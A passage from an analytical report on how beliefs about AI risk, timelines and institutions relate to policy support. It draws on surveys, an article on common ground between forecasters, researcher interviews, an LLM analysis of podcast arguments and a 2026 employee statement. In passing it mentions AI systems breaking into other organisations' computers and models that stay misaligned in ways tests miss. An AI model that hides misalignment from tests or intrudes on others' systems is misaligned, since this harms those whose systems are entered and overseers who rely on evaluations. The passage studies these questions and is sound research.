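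In an experiment more closely related to policy, from the study of subjective experience, Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to imagine working for a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has subjective experience. One random group was told nothing more, another was told that there were no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and a third was told that there were.

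| Support the project | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 42% | 54% |
| No safeguards | 21% | 22% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 56% |

Learning that there were no safeguards roughly halved support for the project, while learning that there were safeguards made no significant difference compared with no information. Everyone was told to assume that the AI had subjective experience, so this belief can't explain the differences between the groups. The result fits the idea that people's views depend on how well they expect institutions to deal with a danger, as well as on whether they think the danger exists. However, the question was about support for a company's project, and the danger was to the AI system, not to people.

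These studies don't establish whether beliefs about AI risk cause support for regulation, because none of them changes those beliefs in a randomized experiment and then reliably measures support for a specific government policy. Such an experiment would need many participants. In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. Suppose that this belief causes the whole difference, and that a text persuades 10% of its readers to see AI as a risk instead of an opportunity. Average support would then rise by only 0.063 points. With a standard deviation of 1.63 in individual answers, researchers would need roughly 10,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If the text persuaded 30% of readers, they would need about 1,200 per group.

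A small experiment that finds no change in policy support therefore provides little evidence about whether beliefs matter. Asking people about their policy views both before and after they read the text would reduce the number of participants needed, though it might make them reluctant to change their answers. Asking about a policy that divides people, such as licences for the most capable models, might also give a clearer result.

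### When the policy view comes first

A correlation between fear of AI and support for regulation would also appear if the policy view caused the fear. Suppose 60 of 100 people think AI is dangerous, and 45 of those 60 want to slow it down, compared with 15 of the other 40. Support is then 75% among the worried and 37.5% among the rest, whichever view causes the other. Persuading ten unworried people that AI is dangerous should add about four supporters if the belief causes the policy view, but none if the policy view causes the belief.

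Party loyalty could lead people to adopt a policy position before they form a belief about the danger. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Some of his supporters may have adopted that position and then decided that the danger was exaggerated. Some Democrats may have moved in the other direction, since their party was attacking his resistance to regulation during the midterm campaign. In the polls that Hendrix compared, the gap between the parties was 10 points in January and between 22 and 27 points in the autumn, which is consistent with this explanation. But the pollsters asked different questions, and several AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers in the meantime, so the polls can't show that party leaders caused the change.

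A policy view can also be a sensible reason for a belief about risk. Someone who thinks the EU's rules are too weak may expect AI to become uncontrollable because weak rules make that more likely. In the German network, the arrow runs from the fear to the view of the rules, but this doesn't settle the direction, because the reverse arrow can often fit survey data equally well. Cremaschi and colleagues also fixed some directions in advance. For example, they didn't allow attitudes to AI to influence voting intention. This is usually reasonable, but it means the network can't be used to test whether attitudes to AI affect how people vote.

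People who have never thought about AI may also conclude that it must be dangerous when they hear that the government wants to license it. And survey respondents may want their answers to be consistent, so telling an interviewer that AI is risky may make them less willing to oppose regulation afterward. If the question about regulation comes first, their answer to it may instead influence what they say about risk.

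Researchers could test these explanations by telling a randomly chosen half of their respondents that the leaders of their own party support limits on AI, then asking everyone how likely a catastrophe is. If the first half gave higher risk estimates, policy positions would be influencing beliefs. Interviewing the same people several times would also help, by showing whether their risk estimates tend to change before or after their policy views. The five polls can't show this order because each questioned a different sample, and the seven-country and German surveys can't because they questioned people only once.

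## What interviews, joint articles and signed statements show about reasons for policies

Surveys usually record beliefs and policy positions as separate answers, so researchers have to infer how the two are connected. In interviews, joint articles and signed statements, people explain the connection themselves, but they are self-selected and don't always know, or admit, why they hold a position.

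### Eleven points of agreement

In November 2025, Asterisk published an article on common ground by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. That July, some of the group had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Their agreement is more convincing because they had been looking for disagreement.

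Much of the article depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept these forecasts:

- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly serve as a tool and spread gradually.
- If strong AGI did arrive within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.
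- AI will probably match or beat human experts on most current benchmarks within a few years.
- AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

They also agree on what to do:

- Invest in alignment research, and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
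- Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, on its own.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test their systems, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to track AI and evaluate models.
- Welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy.
- Watch for companies that use AI to improve AI rapidly in secret.

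The remaining disagreements are mostly about timelines.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Timeline |
| What will limit progress? | Little, once AI automates AI research | The need for feedback from the real world | Timeline |
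| When will AI handle everyday tasks reliably? | Probably within ten years | Much later | Timeline |
| If AI is misaligned, will other controls hold? | Not as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | They will help people to manage AI | AI goals and control |
| How fast will AI change the economy? | Very fast once strong AGI exists | Gradually, because adoption is slow | Institutions |

Both camps expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, so they are closer in their views of AI systems' goals than their reputations suggest. They disagree about whether people could control such systems anyway, a question that also divided safety researchers from academics in Field's survey of 111 experts. They also disagree about how quickly institutions will adopt AI, but the article records no dispute about how well institutions would respond to AI's dangers.

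Some of the agreement would probably last after strong AGI arrives. For example, both camps think transparency is useful even if AI never improves itself. Their agreement about control seems less likely to last. The *AI 2027* camp, though more afraid of AI, thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that people have rigorously shown to be safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for humans.

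The shared list also leaves out the policies that divide the camps most, such as limits on who can obtain powerful models and a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. An author whose median date for strong AGI is 2030 can't wait until then for treaty negotiations to start. So the other camp can only treat the list as a beginning, though Narayanan and Kapoor may consider it nearly sufficient.

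Some of the shared forecasts may also prove wrong before the dates they cover. The authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks too cautious. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee wrote of AI "making frontier math breakthroughs" when signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies.

### Twenty-five researchers on AI that builds AI

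In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of those interviewed worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

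Twenty of the 25 participants interviewed by Field and colleagues ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share is weak evidence about researchers in general, because Field and colleagues recruited seven participants who had published on the subject, eight through conference workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts.

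Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 ranked the risk highly and 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Common reasons for doubt were a shortage of computing power and AI's weakness at choosing which ideas to pursue. Someone can therefore take the risk seriously without being confident that AI progress will become explosive.

In 18 interviews, researchers said that automated research would amplify other dangers, which could happen if progress sped up without becoming explosive. In 17, they feared "adaptation lag", Field and colleagues' term for AI advancing faster than people and institutions can understand it or respond. This fear combines beliefs about timelines and institutional adaptation, and members of the monthly expert panel gave reasons that combined them too. Researchers raised the concentration of power in only six interviews, although the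 paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns.

Researchers disagreed about how directly today's methods lead to automated research. Field writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to be enough to get there. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees suggested that researchers who see a clear path may leave universities for companies, where they see progress first-hand, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Some academics also said that colleagues might mock them for discussing an intelligence explosion.

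Field also distinguishes whether AI can improve itself past human ability from whether the outcome would be good, two questions that people often conflate. Some interviewees thought AI could do this and expected faster science and better medicine. If people's answers to the two questions vary independently, as Field believes, then expecting advanced AI sooner need not by itself make anyone want restrictions. In the survey of AI researchers from about 90 countries, those who thought AGI inevitable were more supportive of fast development, which is consistent with this.

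### Which beliefs went with which policies

Interviewees disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured some kind of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. In the later article, Field goes further, describing agreement on better visibility and more government capacity as universal.

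Field and colleagues compared views on red lines across types of employer, but they didn't publish a comparison of those views with timelines, risk rankings or expectations of explosive growth. The sample would be too small for most such comparisons. Suppose six of the seven current company researchers supported red lines and only three of the nine academics did. If the groups didn't really differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

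A nonprofit researcher who thought automated research "just speeds up other threat models" nevertheless preferred mandatory reporting to hard limits. The same person considered it a serious risk that companies might use their best models only internally, because outsiders would then know less. That worry would naturally lead someone to favor disclosure. Half of the 20 researchers who addressed this possibility expected companies to keep their best models to themselves.

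A company researcher opposed fixed thresholds because AI might cross one without much happening, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less it matches the danger people fear, which is a problem for both supporters and opponents. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

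Most of these objections concern whether anyone could measure and enforce a rule, which the three common explanations only partly cover.

The study has weaknesses beyond the sample. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the figures, including those on red lines. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion before asking how worried people were, which may have made it seem more pressing.

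### What podcast guests disagree about

A much larger collection of arguments comes from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyse 491 episodes. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. DeepSeek and Claude did each step independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision.

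This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible. For each incompatible pair, they searched for the clashing premises and labeled as "roots" the clashes that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

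| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (past or present) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Claims about causes and forecasts made up a much larger share of the guests' disagreements than of their premises, while claims about values made up a somewhat smaller share. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, allowing developers to add safeguards along the way and use well-behaved systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

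Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process its makers cannot fully foresee. The two sides disagree partly about what goals AI would have. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Five speakers replied that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so a designed system would lack it.

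The researchers grouped the arguments by hand and found that 64 were about whether people can engineer AI's motives and keep it under control, 56 were about how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge, and 28 were about human misuse, power and governance. But these categories understate the role of institutions, because 20 of the 35 pessimistic arguments about speed were that technology would advance faster than people could oversee it. So the podcast guests and the 25 interviewees often gave the same reason for concern.

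### How far to trust the models' coding

The finding about values depends on inferred premises, the least certain part of the method. Guests often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. If a model fills in the same unstated value for two speakers, the analysis will show no disagreement about it.

The two models' results also differed. In the debate about existential risk, both found the same conflict in 74% of cases, and they classified these shared conflicts the same way 85% of the time. GPT-4.1 settled the rest, and some of the results are debatable. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether arguments for existential risk can be tested. The models classified this as a factual disagreement, but it is largely about what counts as good evidence.

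Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they compared the arguments with summaries that the models wrote, not with the original conversations, and this check didn't cover the later step of classifying disagreements. The 9,182 pairs also aren't independent of one another, because they all come from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and the excess of causal and forecast disagreements remained clear.

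A larger limitation for policy is that most of the conclusions about existential risk concern the size of the danger. Values could matter more in disputes over a proposed law. When the models compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, both men accepted that AI would eliminate some. Two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent government action. A comparison of the economist Paul Krugman, who rejected a basic income, with the investor Kai-Fu Lee found no root disagreement about values. Two examples are too few to tell how often values matter in policy disputes, but they show why a finding about risk may not apply to policy.

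### One request, many reasons

*Pacing the Frontier* shows people supporting the same policy for different reasons. In the version of the statement with 1,171 signatures, employees of leading AI companies warn that automated research could push AI's capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison later put the number of signers at 1,324.

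The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names and 70 public comments. These are some of the commenters' reasons and views on measures.

| Signer | Reason | View on measures |
|---|---|---|
| Xerxes Dotiwalla, Google | Tests can't yet show that AI will keep behaving well when it matters | Wants the option of a coordinated slowdown |
| Max Kaufmann, Anthropic | AI is moving much faster than expected a year ago | None stated |
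| Stephanie Chan, Google | AI may advance faster than societies and states can adapt | Wants governments and societies to have more options |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment may fall behind | A slowdown or an "indefinite ban" may soon be needed |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | A mechanism invented in a crisis would be a bad one | Opposes pauses that put AI in a few hands |
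| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | Society should be able to buy time | The US should keep its lead and not slow down alone |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | A planned attempt would be better than a sudden one | Pacing could do more harm than good |

The first three reasons correspond roughly to AI goals, timelines and institutional adaptation, so people can support the same policy for different reasons. But the differences are partly in emphasis, because everyone who signed accepted the warning about automated research. No one who signed the request denied that AI might become dangerous.

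Many comments also rest on a belief about how others will behave. Signers say some companies and countries would like to go more slowly but fear that their rivals won't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same situation among companies. One Google engineer hoped coordination would become possible once everyone could see that the others wanted it too. Someone who shares all of these fears might still reject a slowdown if they think China would cheat, and so might an interviewee who thinks nobody could verify one.

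The list of signers can't show what predicts support, because it contains only supporters and we don't know what colleagues who didn't sign believe. Only about 6% of the people on the saved list commented, and those with unusual or strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. Nearly half of the signers worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so some employees may have found it easy to add their names.

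### Agreement that may not survive a higher price

A less favourable reading is that so many people could sign because the text avoids the hardest questions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers don't call for a stop or a pause, and that their comments show they disagree. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, for example, hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

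Journalists described the employees' open letter differently. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, while ABC11 (2026) ran the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

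The comments largely support this reading for measures with large downsides. Carroll thinks a ban may soon be necessary, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Both can want the tools, just as people with very different risk estimates could both support incident reporting in the earlier example. Using the tools to halt a company's work would have far greater downsides, and many signers might oppose it.

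Agreement on one policy also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Willison notes that a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had appeared shortly before without Anthropic's signature. Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on such models but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

Still, the request is more specific than the best-known earlier statement. In 2023, TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It included no specific measures. The 2026 signers name a government, a task and a kind of tool. Some go further in their comments. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding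 regulation now.

In a short survey, researchers could ask the signers what evidence would justify using the tools, whether the United States should slow down if China refused, and whether they would accept a six-month halt to their own company's most advanced work. The answers could show how much the signers still agree when the questions are specific. Asking the same people about AI goals, timelines and institutions would show which of those beliefs, if any, distinguish the signers who would accept such a slowdown or halt from those who wouldn't.
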